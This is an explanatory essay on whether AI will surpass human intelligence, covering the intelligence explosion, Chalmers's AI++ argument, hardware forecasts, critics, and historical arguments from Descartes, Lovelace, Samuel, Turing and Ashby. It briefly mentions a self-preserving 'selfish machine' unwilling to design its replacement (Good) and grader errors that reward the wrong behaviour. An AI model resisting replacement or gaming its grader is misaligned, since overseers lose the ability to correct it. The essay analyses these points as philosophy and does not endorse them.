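# Will machine intelligence surpass human intelligence, and does dependence on human upgrades limit it?

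## What transhumanists claim, and the objection from human upgrades

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to go beyond present human limits, in people, machines or both. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 for humanity transcending itself while remaining human, but the present movement arrived at it independently. In a 1990 essay, the philosopher Max More defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) gives that definition alongside one from a 2003 FAQ, which emphasises ending ageing and enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities.

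Neither definition mentions machines overtaking people, and a transhumanist can doubt that they will. More and Vita-More report that transhumanists agree radical change in the human condition is possible and desirable. Beyond that, "consensus immediately dissolves", and transhumanists dispute how fast progress will go, what form it will take and how dangerous it will be. Most are functionalists of some kind, which makes the idea of intelligent machines easier to accept. They hold that a mental state consists in its causal role (its links to inputs, behaviour and other mental states), so a mind needs some physical medium but not a biological one.

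In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024), a critic of the movement, finds its members divided over artificial intelligence. Many expect digital intelligence to far surpass human intelligence, and some of these want to merge human minds with computers because they see no other way for humanity to survive. Others regard AI as a tool that will add to human abilities without exceeding them, and they look to genetic engineering and drugs to make people smarter.

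In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would reach human equivalence in about forty years and go on to surpass human intelligence. He wrote that the machines of his day needed "parental care", as a newborn does, but that sooner or later they would know enough to handle their own maintenance, reproduction and "self-improvement without help". He argued that culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology.

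The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected much the same and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and that a machine that ran such trials even faster would surpass people by a similar margin. It could also create more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals, a process that the statistician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge called the result the Singularity, the point past which our present models of the future stop working. Three of the four routes he listed to superhuman intelligence involve people: networks together with their users, close links between brain and computer, and improved biology. In the fourth,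 computers "wake up" by themselves. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, bases his whole forecast on that kind of amplification. He predicts that around 2045 nanotechnology will connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and people will merge with AI and think with millions of times their present computing power. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that he accepts that this sets him apart from other AI experts. According to Thomas, Kurzweil rejects the transhumanist label but is among the movement's foremost influences. His main evidence is that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote as it did in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in under two decades, but it measures computation per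 dollar, not intelligence.

The philosopher David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that the minds that surpass today's people will be biological. If parents select and edit their children's genes, each generation can design a cleverer one, but the gains take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. If adults learn to edit their own genes, he expects growth to start slowly and then explode. He admits that the edits interact. Mice with extra copies of one receptor gene learned better, but such mice also seem to feel more pain, so a person who copied the change might need a second edit to offset the pain. "Narrow" AI, software for particular tasks, would run simulations of the edits. The "full-spectrum" superintelligence Pearce has in mind requires consciousness, which he does not think digital computers have.

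The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every chess player doesn't qualify, because chess is only one domain, and neither does a system that is only slightly better than people at everything. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect consists of, so a machine, a brain joined to a computer and a genetically modified person could each qualify. It also doesn't separate two kinds of superhuman mind that Vinge distinguished. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be human-like but run very fast, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never reach one human insight even if it were sped up to do a thousand years of thinking.

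If people enhance themselves, the standard for surpassing them rises. The objection from human upgrades makes most sense if that standard stays fixed at roughly people's present abilities.

### How people make and upgrade an AI model

An upgrade here is any lasting change that makes a system more capable, whether to its weights, training data, training method, surrounding software or hardware. A file of working notes that the system consults in every later task can be an upgrade, but a clever question from a user is not, because its effect ends with the conversation.

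The weights are the numbers in a neural network that store what it has learned. A large AI model has billions of them or more. They start at random values and training adjusts them, so no engineer chooses them one by one.

Training begins with data such as web pages, books, computer code and images. People wrote most of the original text, and people decide what to collect, license and filter out, though they use software for most of the sorting and now add material that other AI models have generated.

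In pretraining, the network reads this text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next token from those before it. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error is −log *p*. A probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The computer then works out how the average error *L* would change with a small change in each weight *w*, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

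*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. The loop repeats over trillions of tokens. People design the network, choose its size, set *η* and the mix of data, and step in when a run goes wrong, but the adjustments are automatic.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that has learned to imitate people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a computer program must pass. With an automatic check, nobody needs to read the individual answers, but someone still has to supply the tasks and decide what earns a high score. An error in either trains the model to do the wrong thing.

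Engineers can also upgrade a model without changing its weights, by writing software that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes, check its own work or divide a job among several copies of itself. Better chips also help, since more computation allows a larger network, a longer training run or more work on each question. Chips involve the most people, including designers, factory staff, builders of data centres and power stations, and those who pay for the work.

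Finally, staff test the finished system and decide whether to release it. A released model's weights usually stay fixed, and the next version comes from further training or a new training run. AI systems already do some of the work in several of these stages.

### The dependence argument

With so many people involved, it is natural to suspect that the machine can never get beyond them. This suspicion has no canonical text, and people who share it do not all mean the same thing by it. Its barest form has two premises:

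1. The machine needs people for its upgrades.
2. Whatever needs another for its upgrades cannot surpass that other.
3. Therefore the machine cannot surpass people.

This is the dependence argument. N(*x*, *y*) means "*x* needs *y* for its upgrades", and S(*x*, *y*) means "*x* surpasses *y*". The first premise is that machines need people for their upgrades. The second is that N(*x*, *y*) implies not-S(*x*, *y*) for every *x* and *y*. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion that machines do not surpass people has to reject a premise.

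Much of the argument depends on what "needs" means in premise 1. Someone has to propose an upgrade, make it, test it and adopt it. On a strong reading, people must do all four. On a weak reading, at least one step cannot happen without them. Suppose a machine proposes a new training method, writes the code and runs the tests, and a manager then approves the result. If the upgrade cannot go ahead without that approval, the machine still needs people in the weak sense. The weak reading makes premise 1 easier to defend but premise 2 harder, because a defender must explain why needing human approval limits a machine's intelligence. A machine may also get human help it doesn't need, as when a company keeps a person in the process for safety although the machine could manage alone.

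"People" is also ambiguous, since the help could come from one engineer, a company, or all of humanity with its libraries and factories. A machine could surpass every individual who worked on it and still fall short of all of them together.

The argument also fails to distinguish three properties of a machine: its level (how capable it is now), its growth (how fast it improves) and its independence (how much of the improvement happens without people). Premise 1 is about independence. Premise 2 is that a lack of independence puts an upper limit on level, and the conclusion is about level alone. Growth is not in the argument, although it is the property that most interested Vinge.

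In an invented example that illustrates the separation, people are at 100 on a scale of capability and three machines start at 40. No agreed scale of this kind exists.

| Machine | Who upgrades it | How it improves | Ceiling | Does it pass 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People, at every step | One point a year | None | Yes, after sixty years |
| B | Itself | Halves its distance to 90 each year | 90 | Never |
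| C | Itself | Halves its distance to 150 each year | 150 | Yes, in the second year |

A system is bounded if its capability has a ceiling. B and C are bounded and A is not, even though A is the slowest at first and the only one that relies on people. C's ceiling is above the human level, so a bounded system can still surpass humans. Premise 2 therefore requires both that dependence creates a ceiling and that this ceiling is no higher than the helper's capability. If premise 2 is true, a machine like A cannot exist.

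Vinge considered a similar argument in his own essay. He allowed that brains might compute far more than most researchers believe, or that the philosophers who deny that machines can think might be right. Engineers might then fail to automate the design work that keeps hardware improving. The work would become too complex for them, and progress in hardware would level off, leaving some very powerful computers that nobody could improve further. Vinge derived this limit from the difficulty of the work, whereas Premise 2 is a general rule about helpers and those they help.

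### The reply from self-upgrading

The common reply to the dependence argument is that a machine might one day upgrade itself. A self-upgrade is one that the system proposes, makes, tests and adopts itself. If a machine could improve entirely through self-upgrades, premise 1 would be false of it and the argument would fail. In his picture of the newborn, Moravec similarly grants that machines depend on people today but expects them to outgrow that dependence.

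Someone who gives this reply can accept premise 2, that dependence on human upgrades would limit a machine, and dispute only whether the dependence will last. Defeating the argument does not prove that machines will surpass human intelligence, since a self-upgrading machine could stall below the human level, as B does. Showing that self-upgrading leads to superintelligence requires further claims about growth and about where any ceiling lies.

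Transhumanists usually appeal to recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. This process can take forms other than a single program rewriting its own code. Good describes a machine that designs better machines, and Moravec describes generations of machinery. Pearce describes biological minds that design their successors, or people and narrow AI that improve each other in turn. In present-day AI, the most likely form is a model that helps to write the training code, generate the data or design the chips for a later model. The later model has different weights and may share nothing with the first except its makers. The system that improves itself is then a line of models, or a whole laboratory with its models, staff and computers.

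A recursive process can therefore include people. In Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", for example, each advance in computing makes the next stage easier to design. By his figures, this process has lowered the price of computation since 1939, with human engineers at work throughout. Recursion alone would therefore not refute premise 1. A line of models would also have to keep improving after people stopped contributing, including the people who make the chips if the models need better hardware.

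## Philosophical arguments that machines will surpass people

The argument behind Vinge's forecast came from I. J. Good. He gave an early form of it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow.

Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, so he proposed letting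 it improve itself, for example by growing larger. The intelligence explosion could therefore happen without self-improvement if machines were willing to design their successors.

Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, since a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company can be too large. He thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy, and he regarded it as "odds on" that no ceiling exists.

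The version that later writers quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

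Good's argument is missing several premises. Defining an ultraintelligent machine doesn't show that one will ever exist, so he needs a separate argument for that. He also defines the machine by comparing it with individuals, but large organisations design computers. The machine could take over their work only if it outdid a whole organisation or if enough copies of it worked together.

Another gap between steps 3 and 4 is that a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Let *I*(*x*) be the intelligence of *x*, and *D*(*x*) the intelligence of the best machine *x* can design. If people (*h*) designed the first ultraintelligent machine (*m*), then *I*(*m*) is at most *D*(*h*). Because the machine is a better designer than people, *D*(*m*) is greater than *D*(*h*). Therefore *D*(*m*) is greater than *I*(*m*), and the machine can design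 something more intelligent than itself.

That argument covers only one generation, and for the process to continue, the new machine must also be a better designer than the machine that designed it. Good's definition only compares machines with people, so he has to assume that greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at design. Even then, the gains could shrink so fast that the machines approach a ceiling, as the hypothetical machine B did. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in Good's thesis. The term means roughly how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

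### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with its premises in the open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse, which is a more demanding standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The argument runs:

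1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban on the research and reluctance would all count, but lacking the capacity would not. If Chalmers had counted everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, his conclusion would have been nearly trivial. Prinz (2013), a critic of the argument, thinks its most serious problem is that human life may end long before any of this happens, which is a defeater in Chalmers's sense.

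Chalmers has two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that the emulation will be AI. Some philosophers deny that the brain works like a digital computer. He replies that engineers could then build systems that use whatever physical process the brain uses. Others say that an emulation might have no mind, but he measures intelligence by behaviour, so the objection doesn't affect his conclusion. The argument would fail if the brain relied on a non-physical process that nobody could copy. He sees little evidence for such a process but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

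The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck. We can learn little about how much luck it needed from its success here, since nobody would be around to discuss the question if it had failed.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously extendible, because improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, since beyond some point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. With machine learning, for example, people can improve the learning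 algorithm or run the process longer. If the first AI came from brain emulation, Chalmers expects the emulated researchers to help find an extendible method.

The argument for the step to AI++ comes from Good, and Chalmers identifies its crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, and a hundredfold increase is enough for AI++, then machines reach it in 49 generations, and the thesis needs to hold only for that many generations. If instead a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started, however many generations follow.

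Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects proportionality to hold on an intuitive measure of intelligence. His evidence is that the small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. The example shows that small differences in intelligence can matter a great deal at one stage of a field, but later gains may still be harder to get, and the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the growth premises on that ground.

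Faster machines may also shorten the time to the next improvement. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version of this "speed explosion", in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured in the workers' subjective time. When machines take over the work, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year because the machines now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total approaches four years however many doublings there are, though physics rules out an infinite number. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate properties, so machines could have a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

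### How much of the argument needs self-upgrading

The first two premises don't require machines to do any of the upgrading. People build the first AI, and when Chalmers explains the step to AI+, he writes that "we will have the capacity to extend the method". AI+ is by definition more intelligent than any human, so if both premises are true, people can upgrade a machine past their own intelligence while doing all the work themselves, which contradicts the dependence argument.

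A machine that relies on people for its design cannot exceed *D*(*h*), the best that people can design. This limit prevents machines from surpassing people only if *D*(*h*) is no higher than *I*(*h*), people's own intelligence, and remains so as people learn more and acquire better tools. Chalmers finds it implausible that our capacity to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, since he sees no reason for the two limits to coincide, but he leaves the possibility open.

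The step from AI+ to AI++ requires machines to do the designing. People could keep extending the method themselves, but Good's reason for expecting an explosion would no longer apply, because the designers would not be becoming more intelligent. The argument doesn't require machines to carry out every part of their own upgrades, though. People could still run the chip factories and approve each new model. If they took a year to approve each one, they would slow the process without limiting how intelligent the machines could become. If they refused approval, that would be a defeater.

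Chalmers mentions one route to human-level AI in which self-improvement would matter from the start. A system far less intelligent than people might improve itself or design a slightly better system, and repeating this could take machines past the human level without anyone building human-level AI directly. He doubts that this is easy, because people are the clearest example of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way.

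### Advantages of hardware and software

Bostrom argues more directly from the physical differences between brains and computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light can carry signals between processors at 300 million metres a second. A skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory. Their brains also tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades.

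Developers can edit a digital mind and observe the effects, which is hard to do with a living brain. They can also make as many copies as the hardware allows, and each copy starts with all the original's knowledge, whereas children must learn what their parents know. Identical copies with the same goal would avoid the disputes that slow down human organisations, and they could pool their new knowledge every hour. A digital mind might also have dedicated modules for engineering or business strategy, as people have for vision.

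None of these advantages requires self-upgrading, since people can buy the processors and make the copies. But several of them concern speed and quantity more than intelligence. The clock comparison overstates computers' advantage, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others each time it fires, and a processor does much less in one tick. Size alone isn't strong evidence of intelligence either. Bostrom himself notes that the human brain is only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. And if the program is no more intelligent than Vinge's dog, it will still have a dog's intelligence when run ten million times faster. Copying, shared memory and lack of fatigue seem to me the strongest items on the list, but they too depend on having a capable program in the first place.

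### The hardware forecasts and their dates

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to work out when computers would match the brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* starts from the retina, the best-understood piece of nervous tissue. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it should take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

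Moravec's estimate in the 1970s had been a hundred times lower, at 10¹² operations, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. *Robot Predictions Evolution* also reports that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by only ten years. Vinge reported a much wider disagreement at a 1992 workshop, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain and others conjectured that they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. Gaps of those sizes would take fifteen and fifty years to close at Moravec's rate.

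Moravec's hardware date has held up well. The fastest consumer graphics cards now perform roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the instructions he was counting. Such a card is not by itself as intelligent as a person, but Moravec allowed more time for that. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with this much computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

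Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have been less accurate. He predicted that a computer costing about $6,000 would perform 20 million billion calculations a second in 2019. A blog post, *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compares this with a desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. Graphics chips offered more arithmetic for the money even then, so the comparison overstates his error somewhat, but the error was still large. According to Computerwoche, he also predicted that computers would be able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025 and that machine intelligence would match the range and subtlety of ours by 2030. Nobody has yet produced a working emulation of a whole human brain. The 2030 date is still ahead, and AI developers have worked towards that goal by training networks on data, without first reverse-engineering the brain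 as Kurzweil expected.

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity rests on a different calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year will add capacity for at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy that same capacity, which Kurzweil compares with that of all human brains combined. This reconstruction estimates how much computation might exist, but not what programs would run on it.

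Chalmers rejects hardware extrapolation for this reason, and thinks that finding the right algorithms is the bigger bottleneck. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. Earlier predictions have already failed. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the century ended. These failures are evidence that forecasters are bad at predicting dates, but only weak evidence against the claim that machines will eventually surpass people.

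### Objections that do not depend on upgrades

Some critics reject the conclusion that machines will surpass people, regardless of who upgrades the machines. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly also thinks every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything.

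However, a machine that did better than people at every intellectual task would surpass them even without a single scale of intelligence. Kelly's objection applies when the machine does better at some tasks and worse at others, because the answer then depends on which tasks matter. Muehlhauser (2012) offers a general measure, an agent's capacity to achieve its preferences efficiently across many domains, but we still have to decide how much each domain counts. As for trade-offs, one data centre can hold many specialised programs and switch between them, though this takes extra resources.

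Chalmers anticipated the objection that his argument needs a single scale of intelligence, and he restated it without relying on intelligence. The new version requires a capacity *G*, which might be programming ability, that people can build into machines at a higher level than their own. Increasing *G* must also improve the ability to create systems with still more of it. Finally, a capacity that people care about, *H*, such as scientific reasoning, must rise whenever *G* rises far enough. If these conditions hold, both *G* and *H* increase explosively. This answers the objection, but whether the abilities are linked in this way is an empirical matter. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, and he calls the extent of such correlations an open question.

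The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that people who call a machine superhuman because it outperforms us at tasks have reduced human beings to performers of tasks. In her view, this leaves out feeling, care and moral responsibility, among other things, and may lead them to value people less. One can accept her argument and still expect machines to outperform people at science, engineering and strategy, since it is about what such a result would mean. It is also a good reason to say "more capable at these tasks" when the evidence supports only that.

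In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017), Adriana Braga and Robert Logan argue that machines will not match human intelligence because they lack purpose, emotion, imagination, curiosity, values and humour. Good had already answered part of this argument in 1962, when he responded to the claim that machines can't have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. If intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, a machine needs only something that functions as a purpose, such as the score that reinforcement learning trains it to raise.

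That reply is less convincing for imagination, which seems to be part of original science. An editor's note printed with Good's essay suggested that human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. If so, machines would lag in fields where such clues matter. But Braga and Logan need to show that the lack of human experience makes some intellectual results unreachable, and listing what machines lack does not show that. Tests are needed to find out how well machines do such work.

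The most technical of these objections is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the brain and nervous system that produce human thought and behaviour. They call this a complex system, meaning that it keeps changing, depends on its surroundings, and has parts that interact in ways no fixed set of equations captures. A computer can only run mathematical models, they argue, and nobody can write an adequate model of such a system. In their view, machine learning doesn't help, because it needs data that are representative of future cases, and a complex system keeps producing new kinds of case.

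William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they have at most shown the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. They have not ruled out new kinds of theory. He adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary, which I think is the stronger objection.

People behave differently from one another and from day to day, yet they all count as intelligent, so a machine could behave differently from any particular brain and still solve the same problems. Evolution also produced the brain without a model of it. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that evolution worked with living matter rather than software, but they would then need to show that this difference limits what software can achieve, not only how closely it can resemble a brain.

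## Philosophical arguments that a machine cannot exceed those who upgrade it

Landgrebe and Smith's objection and John Lucas's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem would both apply even to a machine that upgraded itself. The dependence argument needs a different kind of support, a reason why the ability of the people upgrading a machine should limit the machine's ability. In its strongest version, a machine cannot become more intelligent than the people who upgrade it, because they cannot give it more intelligence than they have.

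W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated this version in order to refute it. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) imagines a critic who argues that because somebody has to design the machine, it can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby found this argument plausible enough to need a careful answer.

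### Descartes on causes

The idea behind the critic's argument goes back at least to René Descartes. In his *Third Meditation* (1641, translation on SparkNotes), he argued that an effect can contain no more reality than its "efficient and total cause", because it has nowhere else to get its reality. He used this principle to argue that God exists, since he thought a finite being like himself could not be the source of his idea of an infinite one. If intelligence is a kind of reality and people are the cause of a machine, the principle seems to imply that the machine can't be more intelligent than they are.

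Descartes's scale of reality is too coarse to rank machines by intelligence. He ranked an infinite substance above finite ones, and substances above their properties. A stupid machine and a brilliant one are both finite substances, so turning one into the other does not move it up his scale. He also applied his principle about causes to heat, which he thought could come only from something at least as perfect as heat. But a person who rubs two cold sticks together can start a fire far hotter than the sticks. Descartes could reply that the sticks and the rubbing contain the heat in some higher form, since he allowed that a cause may contain its effect in that way. But then a machine's makers might also contain its intelligence in another form, without being as intelligent themselves.

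The word "total" causes more trouble for the dependence argument. In the objections that Descartes printed with the *Meditations*, critics pointed out that sun, rain and earth produce flies, although all three are lifeless. He replied that animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or that if they do, then sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. The biology is wrong, but the reply also applies to machines. If a program turns out more capable than its programmers, they were not its total cause. The principle therefore sets no limit until someone has listed everything that goes into the machine.

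### What the programmer puts in

Ada Lovelace made the best-known remark of this kind about computers. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She wanted to keep readers from exaggerating its powers.

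Lovelace's remark limits the machine to procedures that people know how to specify, but allows for answers that people don't already have. The same note explains how the Engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, which are laborious to work out by hand. She had told Babbage that she wanted an example of something the Engine could work out before any person had done so.

The question came up again in the twentieth century between Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Wiener contrasted nineteenth-century industrial machines with those of his own day, which he thought had become effective and even dangerous. Part of Wiener's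 evidence was that programs that learn to play games can develop strategies that baffle their programmers.

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

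Samuel can't have meant "nothing comes out which has not been put in" as a limit on ability, though on its own the line sounds like the dependence argument. He had already built a counterexample. In a 1959 paper on machine learning, he reported that after eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum:

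score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* is a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* is the weight the program gives it. Samuel listed 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he didn't know the right weights or even which should be negative. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played against another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. If a position's score differed from the score Alpha computed by searching further ahead, Alpha changed its weights to reduce the difference. When Alpha won, Beta took on Alpha's weights and the two played again.

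People had given the program its rules, list of features and method of learning, but not its weights. It surpassed the person who upgraded it, but not every human player. In 1966 it played four games against each of two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether machines have a will of their own, which concerns independence more than level of intelligence. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel later commented on Wiener's papers and agreed that computers were taking over many tasks that people had thought of as theirs.

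Burck (1964) used similar wording in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing that a computer's conclusions are the "logical consequences" of the data and program fed into it. That is true, but Alan Turing had explained in 1950 why it is not much of a limit. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he considered a version of Lovelace's remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not fully worked out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody knows the answer. A machine that derives more consequences than its programmer can will know things the programmer does not.

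Turing anticipated the objection that being surprised by a machine only reflects the creativity of the person who is surprised. He replied that this applies equally to surprises from a book or another person. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. That question shifts the burden of proof to anyone who says that people are original in a way that no product of teaching could be, though it doesn't prove that machines are original.

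The claim that a machine cannot exceed its designer is still defensible for programs that contain only the designer's own judgement. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* concedes that a chess program can be no better than its designer if the designer specifies every good move. Even that program would have a slight advantage, because it would never forget a move or get tired. The limit no longer applies if the program instead calculates more alternatives than the designer can and remembers which ones succeeded.

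### Random variation and selection

Turing's answer is enough for programs that calculate consequences. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked how a machine could come to have a better *design* than its designer gave it. He concluded that it can if it uses information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then the person together with the environment, which corresponds to Descartes's total cause.

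The 1956 paper explains the mechanism through an analogy with energy. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, although a medieval engineer might have said that no machine worked by a man could do more work than the man put in. This does not violate conservation of energy, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

Ashby argued that people can amplify selection in the same way. He regarded solving a problem as choosing the right option from a set, and he measured the choice in bits. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. Suppose a man chooses between two plumbers, which takes one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which takes about 15.6 bits. The man's one-bit choice has led to a selection more than fifteen times as large. The extra bits come from the directory, which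 he didn't write.

A machine also needs a source of options, and Ashby pointed out that these are easy to produce. A child doodling symbols will eventually write a correct equation, along with many false ones. The ability to reject the false ones is what makes someone a mathematician. So the designer can let a random process generate the options and build a device that rejects them until one passes a test.

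Ashby had built such a device, the homeostat. Its four boxes of electrical parts acted on one another, and each had a needle that was supposed to rest in the centre. He let a bystander set the connections at random. Whenever the needles strayed, the machine took new settings from a table of random numbers until the needles were stable at the centre. Ashby had specified only this condition for stopping, and he did not know which of the table's roughly 300,000 combinations would work. If only one worked, the machine had made a selection of about 18 bits.

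The obvious difficulty is time. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components that can each take 100 values, which gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, more than any computer could test. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. If each yes-or-no answer could rule out half of the remaining combinations, about 6,600 answers would be enough. Real problems fall between these cases, and Ashby claimed only that his method was not hopeless.

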